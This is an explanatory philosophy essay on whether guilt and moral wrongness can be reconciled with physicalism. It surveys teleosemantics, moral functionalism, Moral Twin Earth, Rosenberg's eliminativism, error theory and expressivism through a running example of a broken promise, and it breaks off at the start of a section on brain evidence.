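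Critics also object that biological functions cannot supply a real "ought". A heart that can't pump blood is malfunctioning, but it isn't violating an obligation. Teleosemanticists mostly agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they regard the norms of functions as descriptive and accept that these norms alone don't imply anything about what ought to happen. They want to explain how a state can be correct or incorrect, which requires a notion of malfunction but not of obligation. Their theory could make guilt a norm-governed state without implying that anyone ought to feel it.

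*The normativity problem* makes the more damaging charge that teleosemanticists must tacitly rely on human practices to specify a function precisely enough for mistakes to be possible, especially the practice of citing beliefs and desires as reasons for what people do. We decide that the frog is after food because that makes sense of its snapping. On this view, evolution can explain how creatures with such practices came to exist, but it cannot explain correctness without appealing to those practices. Neander and Millikan would answer that they use a general rule to pick a link in the frog's history. But since their rules give different results, each still has to justify her rule without appealing to what it would be reasonable for a frog to want.

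### The job that guilt does

Even if a brain state represents that Ana broke her promise, it might be a calm belief. To say what makes it guilt, most reductionists describe its functional role. Kurth reports a model by Grant Ramsey and Michael Deem that covers much of this role. Applied to Ana, and filled out a little, it looks like this:

- *Inputs:* She remembers staying at home, recognises that this broke a norm she accepts, and judges that she was responsible.
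- *Internal links:* The state hurts and keeps her attention on what she did, more than on what kind of person she is. Together with the belief that Ben would welcome an apology, it produces an intention to apologise.
- *Outputs:* She apologises and tries to make amends. The next time she feels tempted to break a promise, the prospect of more guilt counts against it.

The role refers to norms she accepts, not to wrongness, so the description does not assume what the reductionist is trying to explain.

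Kurth objects that shame could play most of this role. Much of the evidence for a sharp difference between guilt and shame comes from the Test of Self-Conscious Affect, a questionnaire that critics consider biased. Its questions about guilt tend to mention helpful responses, such as making amends, whereas its questions about shame mention harmful ones, such as avoiding people. Studies using other methods have found little or no difference between the two emotions in whether people think they violated a moral standard, feel responsible or focus on their actions. Some suggest that shame does more than guilt to make people helpful.

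Kurth objects that Ramsey and Deem's description is too vague to separate guilt from shame, but does not conclude that they are the same emotion. A reductionist can respond by adding detail, as an engineer might distinguish two pumps by the pressures at which they start. But that detail has to come from research that is still unsettled. If one mechanism turned out to produce both guilt and shame, the reductionist could still say that it sometimes plays one role and sometimes the other.

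### Gibbard's norms for guilt

Allan Gibbard used guilt to explain moral judgement in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). On his account, to judge that someone is blameworthy for an act is to judge that it makes sense for her to feel guilty about it and for others to be angry with her. To judge that a feeling makes sense is to accept norms that permit or require it. Accepting a norm is a psychological state that shows in what a person does, feels and says.

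On Gibbard's view, when Ben thinks Ana is to blame, he accepts norms that call for guilt in someone who breaks a promise for a football match, and for anger in the person she let down. His thought can be a physical state even if there is no property of blameworthiness for it to represent. Gibbard reduces the thought that someone did wrong without reducing wrongness itself. His view is a form of expressivism, but a reductionist about wrongness could use the same psychology.

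The account would be circular if guilt already contained the thought that one had done wrong. Nye (2022) argues in *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices* that guilt does not contain this thought. If you walk carefully past a friend's lamp but knock it over anyway, you can feel guilty without judging that you were at fault. According to Nye, it need not even *seem* to you that you were, because you may have no inclination to criticise anyone else who did the same or to think that you deserve reproach.

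This is a useful test, but it may not remove all moral content. Zhao and Meriste both describe guilt without perceived fault, but still trace it to something moral, such as an undeserved death. A broken lamp is less serious, and the thought in that case may be only that your friend has lost something because of you.

Nye also argues from the variety of acts that people have considered wrong, including harming others, using drugs, cloning animals, breaking religious rules and saying certain words. These acts have no obvious feature in common, and the people who condemned them did not all think they hurt anyone. On this view, the judgements are alike because the people who make them regard guilt and anger as fitting.

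Gibbard recognised that a person can act wrongly without being blameworthy. For example, a grieving widow who lashes out at a friend offering condolences may be acting wrongly, but her grief excuses her. Nye therefore connects wrongness with a feeling that comes before an act, such as the feeling that you "just can't" leave someone in trouble. On this account, to judge that leaving would be wrong is to judge that this feeling is fitting. The feeling resembles the felt demand that Mandelbaum described. It is more than a wish to avoid guilt, since someone with only that wish would be just as satisfied with a pill that prevented guilt as with helping.

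Kauppinen (2009), in *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*, doubts that accepting norms for guilt amounts to a moral judgement. In one example, a politician whose affair has become public thinks he should feel guilty, out of concern for his family and so that his apology will be sincere, but he still believes the affair was harmless. The example isn't decisive, because Gibbard can say that the politician, like the person whom a demon threatens with torture, has a reason to *want* to feel guilty but does not think guilt is fitting.

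Kauppinen's other example, from D'Arms and Jacobson, is harder to dismiss. You fire your foreign housekeeper because his presence makes your children unhappy. You think it makes sense to feel guilty, especially since you gave in to the children's bigotry, but you might also think firing him was right, all things considered. Here the guilt seems fitting. Gibbard could say that you wronged the housekeeper even if you chose the best option, but then guilt is fitting when you have wronged someone, whether or not you acted wrongly overall.

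Kauppinen proposes to identify moral attitudes by how they arise. A disapproving attitude is moral if it characteristically results from imagining how any informed and unbiased person would react in the position of those whom the act affected. We would disapprove of Ana in this way by imagining Ben's wait at the door, even if Ben were too good-natured to mind. A brain could carry out this process. But the proposal only identifies which attitudes are moral, and leaves open whether the resulting disapproval is correct.

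### Finding the property that fills the role

In *Moral Functionalism*, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit (2023) define wrongness by the method functionalists use to define mental states. They argue that moral words get their meanings from their places in *folk morality*, the network of ordinary beliefs about right and wrong. Some of these beliefs concern which acts are wrong, some connect moral claims with one another, and some connect moral beliefs with behaviour.

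Here is a miniature folk morality with two moral terms, "wrong" and "ought":

1. Leaving a sick friend without a promised lift to hospital in order to watch a match is wrong.
2. Being late for lunch in order to save a drowning child is not wrong.
3. If an act is wrong, the person ought to do something else instead.
4. People who believe that an act is wrong tend to avoid it.

The next step is to replace the moral terms with variables, X for wrongness and Y for being what one ought to do:

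1. Leaving a sick friend without a promised lift to hospital in order to watch a match has X.
2. Being late for lunch in order to save a drowning child does not have X.
3. If an act has X, some alternative to it has Y.
4. People who believe that an act has X tend to avoid it.

Call these four clauses together T(X, Y). Folk morality is true if some pair of properties satisfies them. Philosophers call this claim a *Ramsey sentence*:

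∃X ∃Y T(X, Y)

The definition of wrongness follows from it:

An act *a* is wrong if and only if ∃X ∃Y [*a* has X and T(X, Y)].

In words, an act is wrong if it has the property that fills the "wrong" place in the network. The definition contains no moral words. The property of *doing serious harm for the sake of a trivial benefit* seems to fit. Ana's choice had this property and saving the child did not. Driving Ben was an alternative that avoided the harm, and people tend not to do what they believe has the property. If the same property fitted the whole of folk morality, it would be wrongness. Ana's guilt would then be correct, and its correctness would consist in ordinary facts about Ben, the match and the hospital.

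This theory would also help explain what guilt represents. If guilt has historically been connected with needless harm, and wrongness turns out to be a kind of needless harm, then guilt may have represented wrongness all along. A reductionist could reject claim 3, that wrongness is not physical, and would no longer need to explain how a brain state could represent something non-physical.

Jackson and Pettit support their theory by appealing to how people argue about ethics. Critics of utilitarianism, the view that we ought to do whatever produces the most happiness overall, object that it could require punishing an innocent person, that it asks too much of people, and that nobody could live by it. Utilitarians try to explain these objections away. If they succeeded with all of them, Jackson and Pettit say, it would be "game over", because nothing more could count in favour of a theory of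 right and wrong. We should expect this if moral words mean whatever best fits the network.

Naturalists of this kind can also answer Parfit, who thought that the concept of wrongness has no gap for science to fill. They think it has one, but that the role that fills it is much richer than a list of effects. Hambly's regress doesn't apply to them either.

The miniature version is defective because *breaking a rule that most people in one's society accept* also fits the four clauses. Hiding a runaway slave in the slave-owning town has this property, so the definition would count it as wrong. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, raises a general form of this problem. Jackson's method assumes that only one set of properties fits folk morality, but several may fit if folk morality is weak enough to guarantee that at least one does. We can add clauses, such as "hiding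 a runaway slave is not wrong", but each addition makes it more likely that nothing fits them all.

Jackson and Pettit propose using *mature* folk morality, the view people would eventually agree on after removing its inconsistencies and the attitudes they "rightly realize need to be jettisoned". But "rightly" is an evaluative word. If maturity means improvement, the definition relies on a standard not yet explained. If it means only whatever people would end up believing, they might end up believing something terrible.

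The theory also leaves open whether anything is wrong. Someone might insist that if an act is wrong, nobody could recognise its wrongness without wanting to avoid the act. If no property meets this requirement, nothing fills the role of wrongness, and the result is an error theory. Jackson and Pettit would rather relax the requirement. When physicists split the atom, they concluded that atoms are divisible, not that there are no atoms. The comparison helps only if the requirement is as dispensable as indivisibility was. For Mackie, morality's authority over everyone was central to what people mean by "wrong", so a property without that authority would be a substitute for wrongness.

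### Cornell realism and Moral Twin Earth

Other naturalists agree that wrongness is a natural property but expect to discover its nature by studying the world, not by analysing what people mean. They rely on the comparison with water that naturalists use against Moore. Richard Boyd and David Brink are leading defenders of this view, often called *Cornell realism* after Cornell University. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* groups them with Peter Railton as "new wave" moral realists.

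According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many versions of the theory rely on causes to connect moral words with natural properties. As a rough example, suppose needless harm regulates how people use "wrong" over time. Children hear the word when someone gets hurt, and adults revise their opinions when they discover harm they had overlooked. "Wrong" would then refer to needless harm, even for speakers who thought it meant disobeying God. The realist can then explain how Ana's brain could come to represent wrongness. If wrongness consists in facts like the snatched toys and tears that affected her as a child, then wrongness affected her too.

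Horgan and Timmons argued against this account in the early 1990s with a thought experiment adapted from Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks like water but is not H2O. When people there say "water", they mean their own liquid, so they are not disagreeing with us about ours.

*Moral Twin Earth* (2011) sets out the moral version. Suppose that on Earth, the property that regulates our use of "right" to praise acts is maximising happiness. On Moral Twin Earth, people use moral words just as we do to praise, blame and decide what to do, but a different property regulates their use, say obeying certain strict rules.

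Suppose Ana and her counterpart, Twin Ana, are both advising Ben, who could make several strangers a little happier overall by breaking a promise to a friend. Ana says this would be right, and Twin Ana says it would not. On the causal theory, they are talking about different properties and both are correct. Yet they seem to disagree, and Ben cannot follow both pieces of advice. If he broke the promise, guilt that represented the Twin property would be correct, while guilt that represented ours would not.

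The argument also threatens non-causal theories. *Moral Kombat* states it generally: if facts about each community determine what its moral words mean, and those facts differ, then the communities' moral disagreements are merely apparent. Moral functionalism faces the same problem if two mature folk moralities could differ. Jackson and Pettit accept that some moral disputes might turn out to be merely verbal, but reply that any theory has to leave this open, because it is an empirical question whether an English speaker who says "morally good" means the same as a Croatian speaker who says "moralno dobro". They add that two folk moralities could overlap enough for most disagreements to be real.

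That reply is fair about translation, but it doesn't explain the apparent disagreement between Ana and Twin Ana, whose words, by stipulation, refer to different things. A realist could say that their conflict is practical, because they want Ben to do different things. Two people can clash in this way over where to eat without either believing anything false. This explains why the clash matters, but it locates the disagreement in what they want done rather than in what they say about wrongness.

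In *Good as Usual* (2025), Williamson notes the practical conflict between the two communities. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) argues that this understates the problem. Suppose a visitor to Moral Twin Earth knows everything about both properties. She knows that breaking the promise would be right, and that it would not be "right" in the Twin sense. She still has to decide which of these facts should guide her, and she can't settle that by learning more about either property.

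This version of Moore's open question concerns what to do and does not depend on what words mean. It is a serious objection to reductionists who hope that identifying wrongness with a natural property will explain its authority. But non-naturalists may not do better. If two non-physical properties each regulated moral talk on a different planet, the visitor could know all about both and still ask the same question.

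### Defining wrongness by fitting guilt

A third approach defines wrongness in terms of the emotions. On the simplest version, an act is wrong if and only if it would be fitting for the person who did it to feel guilty and for the victim to resent her. This seems to explain why wrongness matters to people, and it allows communities with different moral rules to disagree. Ana and Twin Ana would be disagreeing about whether guilt fits the same act.

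Defining wrongness in terms of fitting guilt is circular if guilt consists partly in thinking that one did wrong. An act would then be wrong when it is fitting to feel bad about it and think it wrong. That may be true, but it doesn't explain what wrongness is.

A reductionist can avoid the circle in two ways. Gibbard and Nye describe guilt without any thought of wrongness, by how it feels and what it makes people do. If the lamp case persuades us that such guilt is possible, the definition is informative. Otherwise, a reductionist can define guilt and wrongness together by Jackson and Pettit's method, adding a clause such as "people who believe they have done something wrong tend to feel guilty" and replacing "guilty" with a variable as well. Neither term then depends on a prior understanding of the other. However, this version relies on the whole network to pick out wrongness, so it faces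 Williamson's problem that more than one set of properties may fit.

Removing the circularity does not complete the reduction, because the definition still contains the word "fitting". Gibbard explains judgements of fittingness as the acceptance of norms, which leads to expressivism. A reductionist who wants fittingness to be a property could instead say that guilt is fitting when people would feel it under certain conditions, such as being calm and well informed. This makes wrongness resemble colour, on the view that to be red is to look red to normal observers in daylight. But people on another planet might feel guilty about different things under the same conditions, and Sean Holland used this possibility to extend the Moral Twin Earth argument to such theories. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* replies that the extension works only against theories that tie moral value directly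 to people's responses.

Samuel Mason (2023), who defines wrongness in terms of blameworthiness, discusses another challenge, from people who reject guilt or resentment altogether. Suppose a woman believes that torture is wrong but that nobody should ever feel guilty about anything. If she means only that guilt is useless or cruel, she can accept Mason's definition, because guilt could be useless or cruel and still be fitting. But she may think that feeling guilty always involves seeing oneself as deserving to suffer, and that nobody ever deserves this. She would then think that torture is wrong although guilt about it is never fitting, and she does not seem to be contradicting herself. Nye's forward-looking definition fits her view better, because she can agree that a person holding instruments of torture ought to feel that he just can't use them.

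## Eliminativism, error theory and expressivism

Reductionists look for facts that would make Ana's guilt correct. Other philosophers deny something people ordinarily assume about guilt, and how much of the emotion is left depends on what they deny.

| View | What it denies | What it leaves of Ana's guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism about content | Any brain state is about anything. | An unpleasant state that makes her ring Ben but isn't about Ben or the promise. |
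| Eliminativism about belief and desire | People have beliefs and desires, as everyday psychology describes them. | Whatever brain state neuroscientists find in their place, which may still represent something. |
| Error theory | Any act is wrong. | A real emotion about a real broken promise, with moral content that is never true. |
| Expressivism | Calling an act wrong describes a moral fact. | The whole emotion, and the right to call it correct, though doing so expresses an attitude. |
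| Illusionism | Feelings have the private qualities they seem to have. | A state with guilt's usual causes, effects and content, which only seems to have a raw painfulness. |

### From physics to "nice nihilism"

The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg defends the most sweeping of these denials in *The Disenchanted Naturalist's Guide to Reality*, an essay that the National Humanities Center published in 2009. Steps 1 to 5 of his argument are about thought, and steps 6 to 8 are about morality.

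1. The physical facts fix all the other facts. Physics explains and predicts so much that its success would be an incredible coincidence if it were badly wrong.
2. Physics leaves no room for purposes. Living things look designed, but Darwin explained this by blind variation and an environment that filters out what fails.
3. The mind is the brain, so a belief would have to be an arrangement of matter.
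4. No arrangement of matter can be about another one just because of its structure, composition, location or causes.
5. So there are no beliefs, and nobody has thoughts about promises or wrongs.
6. Nearly everyone shares a core morality, and it affects survival and reproduction so much that natural selection must have shaped it.
7. If this morality were also correct, that could not be a coincidence. But selection did not favour it *because* it was correct, since selection favours useful beliefs whether or not they are true. Nor is it correct because selection favoured it, since selection could also favour racist norms.
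8. So our core morality is not correct, and neither is any other. This is nihilism, but it is "nice" because selection has made most people cooperative.

The two halves are hard to reconcile. If step 5 is right, there are no moral beliefs to reject in step 8, and Ana's guilt can't be mistaken any more than a headache can. Rosenberg says he uses words like "belief" only as approximations, until neuroscientists find something better. But the second half matters only if the approximation is fairly close.

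In the discussion published with the essay, the philosopher Michael McKenna objected that particles' lack of purposes doesn't show that people have none. A car can go fast even though none of its parts can do so by itself. Rosenberg replied that he accepts things that don't appear in physics if they are compatible with it and supported by good evidence. His case against beliefs therefore depends mostly on step 4.

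Rosenberg and Tamler Sommers supported the moral half in 2003 with the principle that if the best explanation of why people believe something does not require it to be true, there are no grounds for believing it. The Secular Frontier's *Alex Rosenberg’s 2012 Argument for Nihilism* objects that there could be other grounds. For example, if a hypnotist made Ana believe that Ben was at her door, the explanation of her belief would not require him to be there, but she could still open the door and look. It is harder to say how she could check a moral belief. But even if nobody could, some things might still be wrong without anyone knowing which.

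### Whether matter can be about anything

Rosenberg supports step 4 by appealing to a feature of belief called *referential opacity*. Suppose Ben is the hospital's two o'clock patient, but Ana doesn't know the time of his appointment. She believes Ben is at home, but she doesn't believe the two o'clock patient is at home. Since they are the same man, any causal or spatial relation between her brain and Ben is also a relation between her brain and the two o'clock patient. Such relations therefore seem too coarse to determine what she believes.

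This is a serious problem for a theory that considers only Ana's relation to Ben. But a physicalist can also consider how her brain stores information about him. One state might be connected to his face and name, and another to the phrase "two o'clock patient", and this difference would be physical. In *the mad dog naturalist*, an interview with Marshall, Rosenberg says that after half a century of work, philosophers still haven't explained how aboutness is possible. That may be true, but it doesn't show that aboutness is impossible.

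Rosenberg (2022), in *How to be an Eliminativist*, adds evidence from rats. Neuroscientists have found cells in and around the rat's hippocampus that fire according to where the rat is, which way it faces and how fast it moves. They can use the order and strength of the firing alone to tell where the rat is and predict its path. Rosenberg concludes that the firing does everything a belief about the rat's location would do, without being about the location. Human brains have the same types of cell in a similar arrangement, so he thinks they contain no beliefs either.

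These findings fit the opposite conclusion at least as well, since we would expect scientists to be able to read the rat's location from the cells if the cells represented it. Rosenberg relies on Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) for what neuroscientists mean by "representation". Roughly, a brain state represents something if it correlates with that thing or shares its structure, and that relation helps explain how the animal succeeds at a task. Rosenberg thinks this falls short of real aboutness, partly because Shea does not require representations to be conscious or to resemble sentences. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* lists Shea's theory among the attempts to explain how content arises from natural processes. And if a map can be about a town without containing sentences, it is unclear why a rat's brain state would have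 to resemble a sentence to be about a maze.

Ana might protest that she can tell her guilt is about Ben. Rosenberg answers this kind of protest with an example from Terence Horgan and John Tienson, the words "dogs dogs dog dog dogs". Most people hear only noise until they learn that "dog" can be a verb meaning "follow". Then they hear a statement that dogs followed by other dogs also follow dogs. Horgan and Tienson think the second experience has a content that the first lacks, while Rosenberg thinks it only involves different mental images. But Ana could have the same image of Ben at his door when she feels guilty and when she is glad he is safe at home. Rosenberg would have to explain the difference by her other feelings and what she does next.

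Rosenberg does not deny that Ana is conscious. *Illusionists*, such as Keith Frankish, accept that her experience seems to have a private, painful quality but deny that it really has one. They think introspection misrepresents our experiences, much as an optical illusion misrepresents the length of a line. On this view, Ana's guilt could still upset her, hold her attention and be about Ben. Illusionists can't accept Rosenberg's view of content, because a brain that can't represent anything can't misrepresent its own experiences.

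### Everyday psychology as a failing theory

Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981) also argues that there are no beliefs or desires, but for a different reason. Veit's *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars* (2022) distinguishes this kind of eliminativism from the more radical view that nothing is about anything. Churchland treats everyday psychology as a theory. One of its laws is that people tend to do what they believe is the best way to get what they want. Ben's sister uses this theory when she says that Ana stayed home because she wanted to watch the match.

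Churchland thinks the theory is poor. It has hardly developed, and it does not explain why we dream, how memory works or what causes mental illness. Everyday theories of physics, biology and disease turned out to be badly wrong, so it would be surprising if ordinary people had been right about something as complicated as the mind. Rosenberg adds that the theory predicts well only for small numbers of people, nearby and over short periods. Ben's sister may be able to predict that Ana will ring tonight, but not what Ana will do in ten years.

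Poor long-range predictions are weak evidence against a theory. Nobody can predict where a leaf will land in a gale, but this doesn't show that there are no leaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports replies that everyday psychology has led to productive scientific research and that a theory can be incomplete without being false. Churchland's supporters respond to the appeal to introspection that people may "see" beliefs in themselves only because they accept everyday psychology, as people once "saw" demons.

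Scientists might replace the theory without concluding that guilt doesn't exist. When physicists discovered that light is electromagnetic radiation, they changed their theory of light but still believed in light. By contrast, nothing in later theories of mental illness resembled demons. Guilt seems more like light, because people can recognise it by its typical causes and effects even if they are wrong about how it works. Paul Griffiths has argued that scientists should drop the general category of emotion, because automatic reactions such as fear differ too much from states such as shame. Even if he is right, fear and shame could still be real.

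### The charge of self-defeat

If no thought or sentence is about anything, the sentence "no brain state is about anything" is not about brain states. Many critics conclude that eliminativism about content is self-defeating. Rosenberg avoids saying that he believes his theory and says instead that the brain stores information.

The philosopher Edward Feser replies that "information" presupposes aboutness. A tree's 33 rings carry the information that it is 33 years old only because an observer can infer its age from them. Without an observer, there are just causes and effects. The growth that produced the rings also thickened the trunk, and rain helped cause that growth, so nothing physical singles out the rings as about the tree's age. Feser says the same is true of the causal processes in Rosenberg's brain. A defender of teleosemantics could answer that natural selection singles out some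 of these processes, but Rosenberg thinks teleosemantics has failed to explain content.

In his later paper, Rosenberg answers a more precise version of the charge, made by Paul Boghossian. To have content is to have truth conditions, which are the circumstances in which a thought or sentence would be true. Boghossian argues that the best arguments against content in thoughts apply equally to sentences. The eliminativist's own sentences would then have no truth conditions, so they could not be true.

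Rosenberg accepts that sentences have no content but denies that this makes them useless. He cites the work of Brian Skyrms, who used mathematical proofs and computer simulations to show that signalling systems can evolve even among microorganisms. On this view, human language is a far more elaborate system for coordinating behaviour. He also thinks that Boghossian relies on a theory of truth that nobody has managed to defend against the liar paradox. (If a sentence says of itself that it is false, it seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true.)

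Eliminativists still need to explain why physics is better than everyday psychology. Rosenberg proposes that some unknown property, which he calls "eurt" ("true" spelled backwards), explains why some theories predict so well. Theories that predict badly and do not improve are "eslaf". Scientists can look for these properties without assuming that any theory is about anything.

This answer shows that the charge of self-defeat does not prove eliminativism false. Before there were any minds, presumably nothing was about anything, and the eliminativist thinks this has never changed. But if so, it is hard to see how anyone could state the view or give evidence for it. The proposal about "eurt" depends on some theories making successful predictions, and a prediction ordinarily succeeds when the predicted event happens. If an astronomer predicts an eclipse on Tuesday, an eclipse that day confirms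 her prediction only if the prediction is about Tuesday. Rosenberg has to explain predictive success without using the idea of content.

If he did, he might also restore a standard of correctness for brain states. The state that makes Ana say "I broke my promise" could be eurt, and the state that makes a delusional patient confess to an imaginary poisoning could be eslaf. Ana's guilt would then be governed by norms after all, though it might still lack moral content.

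### Reasons that bind everyone

Catherine Driscoll, another contributor to the National Humanities Center discussion, defended Rosenberg's nihilism about morality without relying on his view of thought. If "stealing is wrong" meant only that stealing harms society, she argued, this would give people a reason not to steal only if they cared about society. But we ordinarily think that stealing is wrong even for people who don't care.

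J. L. Mackie used a similar idea to defend error theory in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). His argument can be applied to Ana as follows:

1. If it was wrong for Ana to stay at home, she had a reason to drive Ben whatever she wanted or cared about.
2. Nobody ever has a reason of this kind.
3. So it was not wrong for Ana to stay at home.

Many reasons depend on what a person wants, such as a dieter's reasons to eat less. Jonas Olson's *Moral Error Theory* (2014) distinguishes the reasons that trouble error theorists from ordinary facts about rules. It is an ordinary fact that the rules of chess forbid moving a rook diagonally. It would be strange if there were also a fact that counted in favour of obeying those rules whatever anyone wanted.

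Someone could reject the first premise by saying that an act can be wrong without giving everyone a reason to avoid it. In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), Richard Joyce replies that this replaces the concept of wrongness with a different one. He compares wrongness with the Polynesian concept of *tapu*, which involves a kind of contamination. Someone who doesn't believe in this contamination should conclude that nothing is tapu, not that things are tapu in some weaker sense. The comparison supports Joyce only if giving everyone a reason is as central to wrongness as contamination is to tapu, which reductionists such as Jackson and Pettit deny.

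Others reject the second premise by pointing out that reasons for belief also seem to bind people regardless of what they want. If Ana sees a lorry coming towards her, she has a reason to believe it is there, even if she would rather not believe it. If there are no such reasons, nobody has a reason to believe error theory. This objection is less damaging than the charge against Rosenberg, because a theory can be true even if nobody has a reason to believe it.

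In *Unbelievable Errors* (2017), Bart Streumer extends error theory to all normative judgements, including judgements about reasons for belief. He argues that we cannot fully believe this theory, because it implies that there is no reason to believe it, and we cannot believe something while thinking there is no reason to. Even if this explains why the theory seems so implausible, as Streumer claims, it is not evidence that the theory is true.

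Error theory doesn't imply that Ana was morally permitted to stay at home, just as a stone's not being awake doesn't imply that it is asleep. The Secular Frontier quotes Rosenberg's view that the idea of moral permissibility is "untenable nonsense" too. Error theory is broader than scepticism about desert, which allows that Ana did wrong but denies that she deserves to suffer for it.

### Feeling guilty after accepting error theory

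Suppose Ana reads Mackie, becomes convinced that nothing is morally wrong, and still feels guilty about Ben. If guilt includes a judgement that one has done wrong, she is contradicting herself. If guilt is more like a perception, or a way of reacting, her beliefs can be consistent. She would be like the man who feels guilty about his Cuban sandwich, except that *all* her guilt would be recalcitrant.

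Ana might wonder whether to try to get rid of her guilt. In a comment on Rosenberg's essay, Sommers compared morality with a parent's love. Learning that natural selection explains why he loves his daughter does not make him doubt that he loves her. But his love does not depend on his daughter having any special moral property, whereas Ana's guilt is correct only if she did wrong.

In the same discussion, Brian Leiter argued more helpfully that a value's falsity is a reason to give it up only if we value truth more than what the value gives us. If guilt helps Ana be a good friend, and she cares more about that than about having accurate emotions, she can keep feeling guilty without inconsistency. She would be mistaken only if she inferred from its benefits that her guilt was fitting.

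Error theorists disagree about how to live with their theory. Joyce suggests treating morality as a useful fiction. Ana could think "I did wrong" in the way that someone absorbed in a film thinks "the killer is behind the door", and deny it if a philosopher asked her seriously. But a fiction would probably not get her off the sofa when she wanted to watch a match. Olson thinks we should keep our moral beliefs in everyday life and remember only when we do philosophy that they are false. This would make guilt more effective, but Ana's beliefs would then be inconsistent, even if she never thought about them together.

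She could also keep only the parts of remorse that do not require her to have done something wrong. She can be sorry that Ben missed his appointment, want to make it up to him and apologise because she cares about him. None of this conflicts with error theory. But if Ben wants her to admit that she *wronged* him, she cannot sincerely do so.

### Expressing an attitude

Expressivists think error theorists misunderstand what people do when they call an act wrong. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer argued that "you acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money. The rest of the sentence expresses disapproval, as a tone of horror would. If he is right, calling the theft wrong makes no further claim that could be false, and there is no non-physical property that a brain would have to represent. Horgan and Timmons argue that we can't tell by introspection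 whether moral feeling presents a fact. If they are right, introspection doesn't rule out Ayer's view.

Ayer denied that moral judgements are true or false, but later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn allow that they can be true. They usually adopt a *deflationary* theory of truth, on which saying that a sentence is true just repeats it. Someone who says "it is true that Ana did wrong" is then saying that Ana did wrong, which expresses disapproval. Ben can also say that it would have been wrong even if everyone had approved, which expresses his disapproval of letting a friend down even when nobody else would mind. In this sense, an expressivist can agree that Ana's guilt is correct.

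Boghossian's argument against eliminativists also causes trouble for this view. He points out that anyone who denies that some meaningful sentences have truth conditions needs a richer idea of truth than the deflationary one. Expressivists who adopt the deflationary theory therefore need another way to distinguish "Ana did wrong" from "the match starts at four". They could say that the difference lies in what explains our judgements. The match's start time helps to explain why people believe that it starts at four, but what Ana did and what Ben cares about are enough to explain why he thinks she did wrong. A reductionist would reply that if wrongness *is* a kind of needless harm, it may be part of this explanation too.

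### "If Ana did wrong, she owes Ben an apology"

People also use moral words in sentences that do not express approval or disapproval of anyone. Peter Geach used such sentences in the 1960s to argue against expressivism. Here is an example:

1. If Ana did wrong, she owes Ben an apology.
2. Ana did wrong.
3. So Ana owes Ben an apology.

This argument is valid, meaning its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Ben's sister could accept the first premise before she knows why Ana didn't come. She wouldn't yet disapprove of anything Ana did, so "Ana did wrong" can't express disapproval in that premise. If it expresses disapproval in the second, its meaning seems to have changed, and the argument should be invalid, like one that switches between two meanings of "bank". This is the *embedding problem*, or the Frege-Geach problem.

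Blackburn once proposed that the first premise expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of what Ana did without thinking that she should apologise. If Ben's sister accepted both premises and rejected the conclusion, she would have a combination of attitudes that she disapproves of. Critics reply that this would make her mistake hypocrisy rather than a failure of logic, like that of someone who disapproves of gossip but enjoys gossiping.

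Gibbard's solution treats moral judgements as ruling out possibilities. Each possibility is a pair (w, n), where w is a complete way the world could be and n is a complete set of norms. For this argument, there are four kinds of pair.

| Kind of pair | Did Ana do wrong, according to n in w? | Does she owe Ben an apology? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D | No | No |

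A pair of kind D might combine a world where a lorry hit Ana's car with norms that excuse accidents. A pair of kind C might combine the same world with norms that require an apology even for an accident. Accepting the first premise rules out B, and accepting the second rules out C and D. Only A remains, and in every pair of that kind Ana owes Ben an apology. The words "Ana did wrong" pick out the same pairs in both premises, so their meaning does not change.

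This explains why the argument is valid if we can treat accepting norms as ruling out possibilities. But Nicholas Unwin showed that expressivists have difficulty explaining even the word "not". Consider three descriptions of Ben's sister:

- She does *not* think that staying at home was wrong.
- She thinks that staying at home was *not* wrong.
- She thinks that *not* staying at home was wrong.

If thinking that something is wrong is just disapproving of it, the first description means that she does not disapprove of staying at home. The third means that she disapproves of not staying at home. No other placement of "not" gives the second. Expressivists can say that the second describes another attitude, such as tolerating Ana's staying at home. They then have to explain why it is inconsistent to disapprove of an act and tolerate it. We can explain why two beliefs are inconsistent by saying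 that they can't both be true, but expressivists can't rely on this explanation if they explain moral truth in terms of attitudes.

Gibbard compares moral judgements with plans, which can also conflict. Ana can't carry out both a plan to drive Ben at two and a plan to spend the whole afternoon on the sofa. But tolerating an act is not planning to do it, so the comparison does not fully explain the inconsistency between disapproving of an act and tolerating it. Expressivists could make Gibbard's method work by assuming that these attitudes conflict in the way it requires, but they would then be relying on a kind of inconsistency they had hoped to explain.

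### How many philosophers accept physicalism and moral realism

Error theory and expressivism can avoid the conflict between a physical mind and real moral facts, but few philosophers accept either view. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that, in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 51.9% accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 32.1% towards non-physicalism, while 62.1% favoured moral realism and 26.1% moral anti-realism. On a more detailed question that allowed several answers, 10.6% chose expressivism and 5.3% chose error theory. Only 4.5% favoured eliminativism about consciousness, though this does not measure support for Rosenberg, who accepts that people are conscious.

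In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) count 900 physicalists and 1,067 moral realists among the 1,785 people who completed their survey. These counts exceed the total by 182, so at least 182 people, about a tenth, hold both views. If the two views were unrelated, about 30% would hold both. The survey went to 7,685 philosophers, nearly all of whom work in English-speaking countries or publish in English, and only 23% completed it, so these proportions may not be typical. Still, it is clearly not unusual for philosophers to think both that the mind is physical and that some acts are really wrong.

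## Evidence from brain damage, brain stimulation and brain imaging

Physicalists often support their view by pointing out that changing the brain changes the mind. To find out whether this holds for guilt and for reactions to unfair treatment, researchers have studied patients with brain damage, altered healthy people's brain activity for a few minutes, and scanned people as they learned that they had hurt someone. Some of these methods support stronger conclusions than others.

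| Method | What researchers compare | What a difference supports |
|---|---|---|
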